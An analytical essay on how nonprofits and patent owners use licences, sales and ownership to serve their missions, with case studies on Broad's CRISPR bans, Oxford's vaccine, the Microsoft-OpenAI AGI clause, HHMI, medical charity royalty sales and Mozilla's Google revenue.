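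Guerrini and colleagues wanted other patent owners to copy Broad's bans. A single owner can impose a ban without waiting for scientists and governments to agree, and unlike most professional guidelines, the ban can be enforced in court. The parties can tailor it to the technology more precisely than a law could. Because patents expire, Guerrini and colleagues saw the bans as a temporary measure that would give lawmakers time to work out permanent rules.

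Jacob Sherkow, a co-author, was more wary four years later. In *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) accept that private restrictions may work for now but warn that they could quickly be reversed. Voters did not choose Broad's bans and have no direct way to keep them. Broad's directors could amend the contracts with their licensees' consent, and a licensee is unlikely to object to more freedom.

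An article in *The Conversation* makes a related complaint, calling restrictions like these "rare and ad hoc" and saying Broad has not made clear how it chose them or when it would restrict its other patents. This is partly unfair, because Rozen published reasons for the agricultural bans and said Broad had consulted outside experts. But he did not set out a general test for deciding which uses to forbid.

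The article proposes that research institutions create committees to review patents and licences before they go ahead. The committees would include patent lawyers, ethicists, experts on the social effects of innovation and members of the public. They would make it harder for a licensing office to decide alone. The model is the institutional review board, which must approve federally funded research on human subjects. However, review boards have power because the federal government requires them. A committee set up voluntarily could only recommend terms, and the institution could ignore it when a large contract was at stake.

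Critics also objected to Broad giving one company, Editas, an exclusive licence for treatments, fearing high prices and less research. In *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use*, the Broad Institute argues that companies will not invest enough in treatments without exclusivity. It tries to reduce the harm through a policy it calls "inclusive innovation". After an initial period, another company can propose a treatment aimed at a gene that Editas isn't working on. If Editas doesn't start its own programme within a fixed time, Broad may license that gene target to the other company. This gives other firms a chance at a licence, but it also lets Editas take up any target they propose first.

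### Who would catch a breach?

The published contracts show what Broad forbade, but they don't show that Broad has enforced a ban or would do so if it stood to lose a lot. As Scheinerman and Sherkow point out, patent owners have to police their own patents, usually by suing. Broad also has a financial reason to hesitate. Editas has issued shares worth $25 million to Broad and Wageningen University, which owns some of the Cpf1 patents, because Editas's market value passed agreed thresholds. Terminating the licence would hurt Editas badly and could cost Broad future payments.

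The threat of termination is still serious, since Editas could lose the right to use technology its business depends on. I expect a listed company to avoid obvious breaches for that reason alone.

The 105 days allowed for fixing a breach are a weaker point. They suit a late payment, but nobody can undo the birth of a child from an edited embryo or easily recall a gene drive from the wild.

The bans also bind only companies that need Broad's permission. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, and Broad's contracts with Editas and Monsanto did not bind him. Even in the United States, the bans depend on Broad's ownership of the patents, which the University of California and its partners have disputed for years. The Patent Office's appeal board sided with Broad in 2017, finding that its claims on editing eukaryotic cells,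 such as those of plants and animals, covered a separate invention from California's (Sherkow 2025, *A Bare Hope of a Result*). California's side appealed, and the dispute had reached a second appeal by 2025. If Broad lost its patents, companies could take a licence from California alone, without Broad's bans.

### Oxford's vaccine and the end of the pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Oxford planned to use licence terms to keep prices low. According to LSE's summary, the policy published by Oxford's licensing company, Oxford University Innovation, was to offer non-exclusive, royalty-free licences by default to manufacturers that supplied products free, at cost or at cost plus a limited margin. These terms would last only for the pandemic, as the World Health Organization defined it.

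On 30 April 2020, Oxford and its spin-out Vaccitech announced an agreement with the drug company AstraZeneca to develop and manufacture their vaccine (Vaccitech, 2020). According to Fortune (2020), Oxford went back on an earlier pledge at the urging of the Gates Foundation and gave AstraZeneca sole rights, with no guarantee of low prices. James Love, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for access to medicines, said of the pledge, "We actually thought they were going to do that."

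Oxford could change its mind because it had only announced a policy. No manufacturer yet held an enforceable licence under that policy, and the word "default" left room for exceptions. Oxford had also already shared some of the rights. Medicines Law & Policy (2020) reports that Vaccitech held a licence to Oxford's patents, which expire in 2032, on the virus that carries the vaccine into cells. The terms of that licence are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how free Oxford was to license the vaccine openly.

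Oxford had a reasonable case for working with a large company, because a free licence gives a manufacturer permission but not factories, trial results or expertise. In *Oxford University's COVID-19 vaccine*, the University of Oxford reported that AstraZeneca had secured capacity for two billion doses. The Serum Institute of India had also agreed to supply a billion doses to low- and middle-income countries. But the need for a capable partner doesn't explain why that partner needed exclusive rights, or why Oxford couldn't get firmer price terms in return.

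AstraZeneca promised to take no profit during the pandemic. Doctors Without Borders objected that the company could charge up to 20% above cost and could declare the pandemic over as early as July 2021. In November 2021 AstraZeneca said it would start taking a modest profit on new orders, while keeping the no-profit price for poor countries. The World Health Organization did not end its global emergency until May 2023. Oxford's original policy would have let the WHO set the end date, so some buyers would have kept the no-profit price for about eighteen more months.

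### Microsoft and artificial general intelligence

Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that also depended on a declaration. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models but would get none to the new system.

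The exclusion was meant to keep the most valuable technology under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI itself could still sell AGI, so the exclusion protected safety less directly than it protected the nonprofit's power to decide who benefited. It also put the board in an awkward position, because declaring AGI would have cost Microsoft a great deal of money, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for funding and computers. Press reports in late 2024 said the two companies had privately tied the definition of AGI to OpenAI's ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, a test with little connection to the mission.

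In October 2025 the companies rewrote the licence. Microsoft, by then a large shareholder, received rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These rights included models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails, so the board lost the earlier exclusion. It also lost the sole power to declare that AGI had arrived, because an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration. Verification would still affect the share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft, and it would end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods if that access had not already ended in 2030.

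Most of what remained of the AGI clause lasted about six months. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracked the wording, quotes a joint statement of 27 February 2026 in which OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, they amended the contract again. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the company's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

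OpenAI had commercial reasons to agree to the April amendment. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft had hinted at disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business. The amendment let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, which freed OpenAI to license its technology to others. However, reaching AGI would no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. OpenAI had already given up the AGI exclusion itself in October 2025, without ever having used it.

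SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that this revision is at least the third since the start of 2025. A licence term lasts only while the owner is willing to refuse a better offer. Broad's bans have lasted longer than OpenAI's exclusion, but the published terms give no sign that anyone offered Broad nearly as much to drop them.

### Open licences

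An owner can make access much harder to reverse by granting an open licence, which gives everyone permission on the same terms. Mozilla does this with Firefox's code. The Apache licence, which many developers use for software and AI models, expressly grants perpetual, irrevocable copyright permission. If the owner later needs money, it can release the next version under stricter terms, but people can keep using and sharing the old one.

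This is a stronger commitment than Oxford made. Oxford promised to offer open licences and then chose an exclusive partner. Had it already granted irrevocable licences to several manufacturers, it could not have sold AstraZeneca sole rights to the same technology. But it might also have struggled to find a company willing to pay for large trials.

Open release also removes the owner's power to stop dangerous uses. The Open Source Definition, a widely accepted standard for software licences, doesn't allow restrictions on what the software is used for, so a licence with Broad's four bans would not qualify. Some AI developers publish model weights under custom licences that forbid harmful uses. A developer has a legal claim against a user who breaks those terms, but it may not know who has downloaded the model, and ending a user's licence does not delete their copy.

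Broad combines open access for researchers with restrictions on companies. Academic and nonprofit researchers need no written licence, and the repository Addgene has sent more than 75,000 samples of DNA and other materials from one Broad laboratory to institutions in 79 countries. Those institutions can share materials they make with other nonprofits. This has been good for research, but it gives Broad much less contractual control over a university laboratory than over Editas. Guerrini and colleagues report that Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at MIT, planned to keep some control over academics by enforcing gene drive patents against researchers who did not disclose their plans and safety precautions.

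Esvelt's approach depends on having a patent, and on researchers working where a court will enforce it. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights has fewer ways to enforce its terms. If it later discovers that the model can help people make a biological weapon, it can withhold the next version, but it cannot recall copies people already have.

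## Did medical charities serve their missions better by selling the asset?

A charity can sell a technology instead of trying to control it, and spend the money on its mission. The largest example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which owned a defence company for 32 years and spent very little on research for most of that time. It sold the company in 1985 and became one of the richest medical charities in the world. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and the British charity LifeArc later sold royalties on drugs they had helped develop but never controlled.

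### A medical charity that owned a defence company

In 1953 the Hughes Tool Company was an important US military supplier, but its owner, the industrialist and film producer Howard Hughes, failed to make decisions and refused to let his executives make them. According to Brinkley, in *The Richest Foundation* (1986), the Air Force secretary threatened to cancel the company's contracts and gave Hughes 90 days to fix the problem.

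On the ninetieth day Hughes set up HHMI and a new Hughes Aircraft Company. He moved the defence electronics business into the company, then gave all the company's shares to HHMI, whose charter committed it to promoting basic science, mainly medical research, for the benefit of mankind. He made himself HHMI's only trustee, so he still controlled Hughes Aircraft.

Hughes also kept much of the cash. HHMI started with an $18 million debt, and its lease and repayment agreements sent most of what it received from Hughes Aircraft in its first decade back to Hughes Tool, which he owned. HHMI spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year. Wernick's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* puts its total support for research between 1953 and Hughes's death in 1976 at about $63 million, or less than $3 million a year.

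Brinkley calls the arrangement a tax dodge. In 1955 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took the same view, ruling that HHMI was "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". The IRS reversed itself in 1957, less than three months after Hughes lent $205,000 interest-free to the brother of Vice President Richard Nixon. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that Hughes got the ruling in return for the loan.

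Some evidence suggests that Hughes cared about medicine. Wernick notes that Hughes's 1925 will called for a medical research institute, and that by 1951 he was paying the salaries of six research fellows himself. But in the late 1960s he tried to make HHMI cover Hughes Tool's losses and schemed to move the institute to Las Vegas if the government would stop testing nuclear weapons in Nevada, though neither plan worked.

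### The fight for control

Hughes died without naming a successor as HHMI's trustee. Whoever controlled HHMI would also control Hughes Aircraft, which by 1982 had 64,300 employees and annual sales of $4.4 billion. In 1978 Delaware's attorney general and an administrator of Hughes's estate asked a court to appoint a new trustee. HHMI's executive committee, which managed the charity, responded by amending the charter to abolish the position of trustee, leaving itself in charge.

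The committee relied on a single sentence in HHMI's 1971 bylaws, and the court had to decide whether Hughes had ever approved it. That was hard to establish because by then he communicated almost entirely through a handful of aides, usually by word of mouth. But he had been furious about a similar sentence in earlier bylaws and had forced two committee members to resign over it. In January 1984, in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that he had never adopted the sentence. It declared the committee's amendment void and reluctantly concluded that it would have to name the trustees itself.

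The attorney general's office then chose four trustees, HHMI chose four, and those eight chose a ninth. The deputy attorney general in charge searched published lists of wealthy and influential people for candidates whom large sums of money would not intimidate. The new board included the president of the University of Chicago, a former chairman of DuPont and Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, who became HHMI's first full-time president.

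HHMI had already tripled its research spending, from $18 million in 1981 to $56 million in 1983, without selling any shares. Brinkley reports that HHMI's officers hoped the extra spending would help sway the judge. HHMI could probably have spent much more under Hughes too, if he had wanted it to.

### The sale to General Motors

The new trustees of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) had to deal with the IRS, which thought HHMI spent too little on research to qualify for its tax status. A tax-exempt medical research organisation had to spend the equivalent of 3.5% of its endowment each year. HHMI's only large asset was a private company with one shareholder, so there was no market price from which to calculate the 3.5%. HHMI and the IRS also disagreed about whether HHMI was a private foundation, a status that would have restricted its ownership of a business.

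In June 1985 HHMI's trustees accepted General Motors' bid of about $5.2 billion for Hughes Aircraft over bids from Ford and Boeing. They deliberated for nine hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985). Brinkley writes that pressure from the IRS had left HHMI little choice but to sell.

The sale price determined how much HHMI should be spending. At the required 3.5%, an endowment of $5.2 billion meant spending $182 million a year, more than three times what HHMI had spent in 1983. HHMI settled with the IRS in 1987. Wernick reports that it paid the government $35 million and agreed to spend $500 million over the next decade on top of the 3.5%.

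HHMI took part of its payment for the company in stock. In Powledge's *Choppin On Hughes And Its New Ventures*, Purnell Choppin, Fredrickson's successor, said that the deal consisted of $2.7 billion in cash or its equivalent and 50 million shares of a new class of General Motors stock. Nearly half of the endowment therefore still depended at first on one company, which HHMI no longer controlled.

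The table shows how research spending changed. The latest figure is from HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), and the earlier ones are from Brinkley, Wernick, and The Scientist's *Donald Fredrickson*.

| Year | Annual spending on research | HHMI's situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Under $45,000 | Hughes is sole trustee |
| 1975 | About $3 million | Hughes's last full year |
| 1981 | $18 million | Lawsuit over control under way |
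| 1983 | $56 million | Court about to rule |
| 1986 | Over $180 million (planned) | First year after the sale |
| 1988 | $230 million (whole operating budget) | First year after the tax settlement |
| 2025 | $846.5 million | Endowment invested widely |

HHMI spent nearly five times as much on research in 2025 as in 1983, after adjusting for inflation. Its net assets had grown to $27.6 billion by August 2025. Its investments returned about $3.1 billion that year, roughly three times its total expenses.

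The sale clearly helped the mission, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement it caused. Without it, the same trustees might have raised spending a good deal by making Hughes Aircraft pay larger dividends. But they would still have depended on a single defence contractor, and would have had to choose each year between research and the company's need for investment.

HHMI gave up very little by selling Hughes Aircraft. Its mission was no particular reason to run a defence company, and the Delaware court observed that the executive committee had simply accepted the judgment of Hughes Aircraft's managers. The trustees sold to the highest bidder, so we can learn little from the sale about whether they would have sacrificed money for the mission.

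### What HHMI keeps when it gives away an invention

HHMI still produces valuable intellectual property because it employs scientists who run laboratories at universities and hospitals across the United States. Under HHMI's *Intellectual Property Protection and Licensing at Host Institutions*, these scientists assign their inventions to HHMI. HHMI then transfers ownership to the host institution, which decides whether to patent them and finds companies to license them.

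HHMI keeps a free, irrevocable licence to use the invention for research, and can normally extend that permission to other nonprofits and to governments. The host needs HHMI's approval to transfer ownership, and must normally send HHMI a nearly final draft of each licence. Academic scientists must be able to get research tools free or cheaply, without "reach-through" terms that would give the tool's owner a claim on their discoveries. Each licence must also make HHMI a third-party beneficiary, which generally lets HHMI enforce the terms written for its benefit without signing the contract.

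HHMI has a march-in power much like the government's under the Bayh-Dole Act. According to its *Intellectual Property Guide for Host Institutions* (2023), HHMI can require a host to license or distribute an invention when public health or safety calls for it and the host has not taken effective steps to bring it into use. HHMI tells hosts not to expect this unless they have clearly failed to make a good-faith effort to find a licensee. Because the power is designed for neglected inventions, it would be poorly suited to a drug that is on the market at a very high price. HHMI also lets the host decide how much to charge for a licence, and overall these rules protect other scientists much better than they protect patients.

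The host and HHMI divide the income in one of three ways, depending on their agreement. Suppose HHMI's scientists contributed 60% of an invention that earns $1 million after the permitted deductions.

- Under the proportional method, HHMI receives half of its scientists' share, or 30%, which is $300,000. It pays the same proportion of the patent costs.
- Under the equal method, it receives half of the income, or $500,000, and pays half of the costs.
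- Under the revenue-only method, the host pays all the costs. HHMI gets nothing until the income passes $100,000, and then a tenth of its proportional share, or 3%. That is at most $30,000.

HHMI doesn't accept shares in the companies that license its scientists' inventions, because owning them could create a conflict of interest. If a host institution takes shares as payment, it holds them, decides when to sell and sends HHMI its part of the cash. HHMI therefore has no shareholder vote, but it still gets more money if the company does well. The rule doesn't cover HHMI's own Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. According to its accounts, HHMI may in future hold shares directly in companies formed around inventions made there.

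HHMI can afford these terms because its intellectual property and other income came to only $38.1 million in the year to August 2025, about 1% of its revenue and investment return. A university licensing office that has to cover its own costs would find it much harder to insist on cheap research tools.

### Publishing without restrictions

HHMI has also become stricter about open publication. Since 1 January 2026, its *Immediate Access to Research* policy has required HHMI scientists to post their main research articles as preprints, which are papers made public before journal review. They must post the first version by the day they submit the paper to a journal. Anyone may reuse the preprint, including commercially, if they credit its authors.

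When HHMI decides whether to renew a scientist's funding, it treats the latest preprint as the official version, even if a journal has published the paper. HHMI laboratories can't use their budgets to pay for open access in hybrid journals, which charge for subscriptions but let authors pay to make individual articles free to read. For now, they can still pay fees to fully open journals.

These rules cost HHMI almost nothing in licensing income, because an open licence on an article doesn't give away the patent on the invention it describes. The host does need to apply for the patent before the article is published, since in many countries publishing first destroys the right to one. The main burden falls on scientists whose future employers may still care about prestigious journals. The policy suits a mission of spreading knowledge, but would be a poor fit for an organisation that sometimes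 needed to keep a discovery secret.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's royalties

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that causes sticky mucus to build up in the lungs and other organs. It is rare, so drug companies had little commercial reason to work on it. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, decided to pay them to do so. Medical Xpress' *Foundation sells $3.3B in Vertex drug royalties* (2014) reports that the foundation approached the predecessor of Vertex Pharmaceuticals in 1998. By 2014 the foundation had committed $150 million to Vertex's research, according to BioCentury's *CF Foundation sells royalty rights for $3.3B* (2014).

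In return, the foundation received a percentage of sales of any resulting drugs. The first, Kalydeco, won approval in 2012 and treats an underlying genetic cause of the disease in some patients. BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014) reports royalty rates ranging from single digits to the low teens or just below. The foundation had no power to run Vertex or set its prices, so it held cash-flow rights without control rights.

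In November 2014 the foundation sold those royalties to Royalty Pharma, a company that invests in drug royalties, for $3.3 billion in cash. The price was 22 times what the foundation had committed to Vertex. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2014) said the money would pay for new treatments, care and patient programmes, and the search for a permanent cure. Royalty Pharma (2014) called the deal the largest purchase of drug royalties ever completed.

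The foundation kept an interest in the royalties. According to ChemDiv's *Royalty Pharma tops its record-setting $3.3B deal with CF Foundation*, it would receive half of the royalties on Vertex's annual sales of the drugs above $5.8 billion. In November 2020, with sales close to that threshold, Royalty Pharma agreed to buy this remaining interest for $575 million, plus another $75 million if the drugs reached an agreed milestone (Royalty Pharma, 2020).

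With hindsight, Royalty Pharma got a good deal. If the royalties averaged 9%, annual sales of $5.8 billion would bring in about $520 million a year, so seven years at that level would more than repay the $3.3 billion. But in 2014 Kalydeco was the only one of these drugs on the market, and the others could have failed. A charity that depends on royalties from one company's drugs has good reason to sell some of those royalties to reduce its risk, particularly when its patients need new treatments soon.

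### Drug prices and the conflict of interest

Vertex launched Kalydeco at a list price of about $294,000 per patient per year. Critics, including some doctors who treated the disease, objected that the foundation was profiting from the price of a drug that donations had helped to fund. They also saw a conflict of interest, because the foundation spoke for patients but earned more when patients and their insurers paid more.

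At a 10% royalty, the foundation would receive about $29,400 a year for each patient paying the full price. If Vertex halved the price, the foundation would receive $14,700 less per patient, and its total royalties would fall unless the lower price brought in many more patients. The foundation therefore had a financial reason not to press Vertex for a lower price, whether or not that affected its behaviour.

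The foundation replied that Vertex set the prices and that the royalties went back into helping people with the disease. When it announced the sale, it also argued that upfront funding reduces companies' risk and ensures that nobody ignores a rare disease. This is a strong defence of the original investment, since a very expensive drug is usually better for patients than no drug, because prices can fall and insurers can pay. It is a weaker answer to the charge of a conflict of interest, because an organisation can have a stake in a price without setting it.

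The 2014 sale removed most of that stake, so the foundation could later campaign for lower prices without reducing its own regular income. However, it kept a share of royalties on very high sales until 2020, so it still had an interest in Vertex's success. Royalty Pharma also presumably based its $3.3 billion offer on the prices it expected Vertex to charge, which means the foundation had already benefited from those high prices when it became freer to criticise them.

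Keeping the royalties would not have given the foundation much power over the price either. If it had waived a 10% royalty and Vertex had passed on the full saving, a $294,000 drug would still have cost about $265,000. The foundation's best chance to influence the price came much earlier, when it negotiated the research funding. It could have asked for a price cap or for cheap supplies in poor countries, much as Broad later reserved a say over patent enforcement in developing countries. Vertex's predecessor might have refused, and the foundation had few other companies to turn to.

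### LifeArc and Keytruda

In 2007 the charity LifeArc, then called MRC Technology, helped to humanise an antibody, which means altering an animal antibody so that the human immune system is less likely to attack it. The antibody became Keytruda, a cancer drug sold by Merck (called MSD outside the United States), and LifeArc received a royalty.

Private Capital Journal (2019) reports that LifeArc sold a small part of the royalty in 2016 for $150 million. In May 2019, LifeArc sold a further portion to a subsidiary of Canada's public pension fund for $1.297 billion. Covington (2019), the law firm that advised the charity, said the deal made LifeArc one of Britain's leading medical research charities by the size of its investments.

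LifeArc had contributed one technical step to Keytruda, which another company developed and sold. It had no say over the drug's price, so selling did not mean giving up any. Keytruda patients also did not support LifeArc as members or donors in the way that families affected by cystic fibrosis supported the foundation. Selling made sense for much the same reason as at HHMI, since a diversified fund could support research more reliably than income from one drug.

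### What a charity gives up when it sells

All three charities could advance their missions more with cash than with the assets they sold. Selling also made it easier for them to act independently. HHMI's trustees no longer had to oversee a weapons maker, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation could argue about drug prices with much less of its income at risk.

What a charity gave up for that independence depends on what it owned. HHMI sold control of a company, so after 1985 it had no vote on what Hughes Aircraft built or whom it supplied. If HHMI's mission had included keeping certain weapons off the market, the sale would have been a serious loss. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and LifeArc sold only claims to income. They had already accepted in their original agreements that companies would decide how to price and use the drugs.

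A seller can keep some influence by writing it into the contract, as HHMI does when it hands an invention to a university but keeps the right to use it for research. That condition hardly affects what a drug company will pay. But a company that had to promise not to sell the resulting product would have little reason to buy the invention.

Money from a sale is therefore a poor substitute for control when a nonprofit's mission is safety. If the OpenAI Foundation sold its shares in OpenAI and gave up its power over the board, it could make much larger grants, including for safety research, but it could no longer stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Selling could still be the better choice if competitors already had equally dangerous models and blocking OpenAI's releases was achieving little. The foundation would need to be fairly sure of that before selling, because it would be unlikely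 to regain control.

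## How has Mozilla kept its mission while living on search revenue?

Unlike the medical charities that sold their assets, the Mozilla Foundation has kept full ownership of the company that makes the Firefox browser, so no investor can outvote it or claim a share of the profits. But most of the company's income comes from Google, which makes Chrome, Firefox's biggest competitor. Mozilla's mission is to keep the internet open and accessible to everyone, and that often means opposing what Google does.

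### Who owns Firefox

Open-source developers led by former engineers from the browser company Netscape created the Mozilla Foundation in 2003. According to a court brief by Mozilla (2025), the foundation launched Firefox the next year as an alternative to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which then had a monopoly. In 2005 the foundation set up the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company, to run Firefox's commercial side.

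The foundation is the corporation's sole owner, so it bears the whole loss when the corporation gives up income, but there are no other shareholders to object. Mozilla's *Building a balanced portfolio* describes the organisation's shareholders as "the people of the internet". Those people have no vote, so in practice the foundation's directors decide what the mission requires.

The Mozilla Public License lets anyone copy, change and sell Firefox's code, provided they publish their changes to the files the licence covers. The foundation keeps control of the names and logos. For about ten years, the free operating system Debian shipped the browser as Iceweasel because Mozilla would not allow the Firefox name on a version with unapproved changes.

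A competitor can take Firefox's code, but not the users who look for Firefox by name. The open licence gives those users some protection, because if Mozilla filled Firefox with trackers, somebody could publish a version without them. Tor Browser and Waterfox already use Firefox's engine. However, these small projects rely on Mozilla for most of the engineering, including security fixes, so they would struggle if Mozilla stopped work.

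The foundation's companies also pay it to use the trademarks. Mozilla reports that in 2023 the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the corporation and other Mozilla entities, and $7.8 million in donations and grants. Its charitable programmes therefore depend on search revenue too.

### How a search box earns money

Firefox sends searches to its default search engine, which is Google in most countries. Each request includes a code that identifies Firefox as the source. Google shows advertisements with the results and gives Mozilla a share of what advertisers pay when users click on them.

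Mozilla's exact share of search advertising revenue is confidential. If a thousand searches brought in $30 from advertisers and Mozilla's share were 40%, it would receive $12. It would receive less if people left Firefox, switched to a search engine that paid Mozilla less, or blocked the advertisements.

Royalties from Google and other search companies made up $510 million of Mozilla's $593 million revenue in 2022, or 86%. Fortune (2024) attributed the full $510 million to Google, which slightly overstates Google's share. In 2023, revenue rose to about $653 million, but royalties fell to about $495 million. Mozilla had hoped that income from subscriptions and advertising would make up for falling royalties, but that income also fell, according to gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024). Expenses rose by $71 million to $496 million, with more than half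 of the increase going to software development.

Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue. Mozilla told the court that losing Google's payments would cut its American revenue by about 85%.

### The Yahoo contract

Google was Firefox's default search engine from 2004 to 2014. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of the foundation and former chief executive of the corporation, testified that Google had the best product and had accepted Mozilla's conditions. Mozilla would not sign an exclusive contract, and it required that users be free to choose another search engine.

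In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox in the United States, although it still thought Google was better. Mozilla says it wanted to promote competition in search. Yahoo also guaranteed a minimum payment, reportedly $375 million a year, which was more than Google had been paying.

Users disliked the change. Many switched to another search engine, and some left Firefox. A later internal analysis concluded that the risk Mozilla took in 2014 had harmed Firefox and left Mozilla "in a weaker position". Baker testified that Mozilla had required the guarantee because the move was so risky. Mozilla said the effects would have been ruinous without it.

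Mozilla ended its search contract with Yahoo in 2017, after Verizon bought Yahoo, and went back to Google. The contract reportedly let Mozilla leave if it found Yahoo's new owner unacceptable and still collect the guaranteed payments through 2019. The companies sued each other, and Mozilla's accounts for 2019 included about $338 million from the settlement.

Mozilla had a guaranteed income when it left Google in 2014, and its search traffic and revenue rose when it returned, so neither decision is good evidence that it would give up money for its mission. It lost users, but it doesn't seem to have expected to lose so many. More importantly, Mozilla could leave Google because another company was willing to pay.

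### Copy protection and tracking

Also in 2014, Mozilla had to decide whether Firefox would support the copy-protection software that Netflix and other online video services wanted browsers to run. Users could not inspect or change that software, which conflicted with Mozilla's commitment to open code. But Google, Microsoft and Apple had accepted it, and Mozilla feared that people would abandon a browser that couldn't play films.

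Mozilla gave in and agreed to support a closed component from Adobe, but it restricted what the component could access on a user's computer and let users turn it off. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns against such software, condemned the decision.

Mozilla had a commercial reason to support copy protection, because refusing would have driven away users and so reduced its royalties. But it also needs users for its mission, because website developers and standards bodies can ignore a browser that hardly anyone uses. And refusing would probably not have kept copy protection off the web, since every other major browser supported it.

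Mozilla was slow to block tracking by default. In 2013 it planned to make Firefox reject many of the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites, then delayed the plan after the advertising industry protested. It did not turn on tracking protection for all users until 2019. Other browsers adopted similar measures, and Apple publicly thanked Mozilla for inspiring its own anti-tracking policy.

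This protection probably cost Mozilla little directly. Google can choose a search ad based on the words a person types, so most of Mozilla's royalties don't depend on tracking people across other websites. The bigger risk was that Google would offer worse terms at the next renewal, but the two companies extended their agreement in 2020.

Ad blockers are a better test because they can remove the search ads that fund Mozilla. Firefox still supports powerful ad blockers that no longer work in Chrome. In December 2025 Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the corporation's new chief executive, told The Verge that blocking ad blockers in Firefox could bring in another $150 million, but he didn't want to do it because it felt "off-mission".

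That sum is nearly a quarter of Mozilla's 2023 revenue, though it is only an executive's rough estimate. Mozilla would also probably lose some of the people who use Firefox for its ad blockers. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of Mozilla turning down money for its mission.

### User data and advertising

In February 2025 Mozilla published its first terms of use for Firefox. The terms appeared to give Mozilla a broad licence to use anything people typed or uploaded through the browser. Mozilla also removed from its website a promise never to sell users' personal data.

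Many users objected, and within days Mozilla rewrote the terms to say that it needed the rights to operate Firefox and did not own users' content. It did not restore the old promise, explaining that some laws define a "sale" very broadly and that it shares some data with partners to keep Firefox commercially viable, after removing identifying details or combining many users' data. Firefox earns money from advertisements on its new tab page and sponsored suggestions in its search bar. Under those laws, keeping an absolute promise might have required Mozilla to give up some of this income, and it weakened the promise instead.

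Mozilla has also tried to build an advertising business that respects privacy. In 2024 it bought Anonym, a company that measures the effectiveness of ads without giving advertising platforms data about individual users. The following month it added an experimental ad-measurement feature to Firefox, turned on by default. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria, arguing that Mozilla should have asked users first.

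Mozilla accepts that its privacy rules limit the advertising it can sell and its income. When government lawyers pointed to another independent browser company with a successful advertising business, Muhlheim replied that many of that company's practices didn't fit the way Mozilla works. This suggests that the mission costs Mozilla some income, but Mozilla gave this evidence while trying to convince a judge that it couldn't replace Google's money, so it had a reason to emphasise the limits.

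### Mozilla's side in the Google case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying browser and phone companies to make it the default. The US Justice Department and a group of states then asked him to ban nearly all such payments. Mozilla supports competition on the internet, but a ban meant to increase competition in search could have put Mozilla out of business.

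In May 2025 Mozilla asked the judge to exempt independent browser developers from the ban. Their agreements accounted for 2.3% of Google's American search traffic, and the government's own economist had estimated that including them would move 0.6% of Google's market share to other companies. An exemption would therefore have saved Firefox with little harm to competition in search.

Mozilla also argued that it couldn't simply sell the default to Microsoft for its search engine, Bing. In an experiment in 2021 and 2022, Mozilla changed some users' default to Bing. About 35.5% of them switched away, mostly to Google. The rest kept Bing, but they accounted for a much smaller share of searches and ad clicks than those who went back to Google. Mozilla also expected Microsoft to pay less once Google could no longer bid against it.

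The experiment supports Mozilla's claim about revenue but also the government's case about defaults, since nearly two-thirds of users kept a search engine they had not chosen.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in September, rejected the ban on Google's payments. Mehta accepted that a ban could help restore competition, but he thought the risk to browser developers, phone companies and consumers was too great. He cited Muhlheim's fear of a "downward spiral" in which Firefox lost revenue, became a worse browser and then lost more users. Google could continue to pay, but it could not demand exclusivity or make payments conditional on a partner keeping its search engine in place for more than a year. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

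Laura Chambers, then Mozilla Corporation's chief executive, called the ruling "encouraging", according to MLex's *Mozilla says remedy order in US DOJ's Google search suit 'encouraging'* (2025). But Mozilla objected to limiting contracts to one year and backed Google's proposal to allow longer ones, MLex's *Mozilla backs Google on multi-year agreements remedy in US search monopoly case* reports. The final judgment in December 2025 kept the one-year limit. Annual contracts give competing search companies more chances to bid, but they make it harder for Mozilla to plan browser development, which takes years.

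The rules took effect in February 2026, and both sides appealed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) argues that Mehta should have decided whether a ban was necessary to restore competition before considering the harm to companies like Mozilla, and that the public interest does not lie in "letting market participants share monopoly rents". The American Antitrust Institute (2026) also asked the appeals court to end payments for defaults. By late October, the court had not scheduled oral argument.

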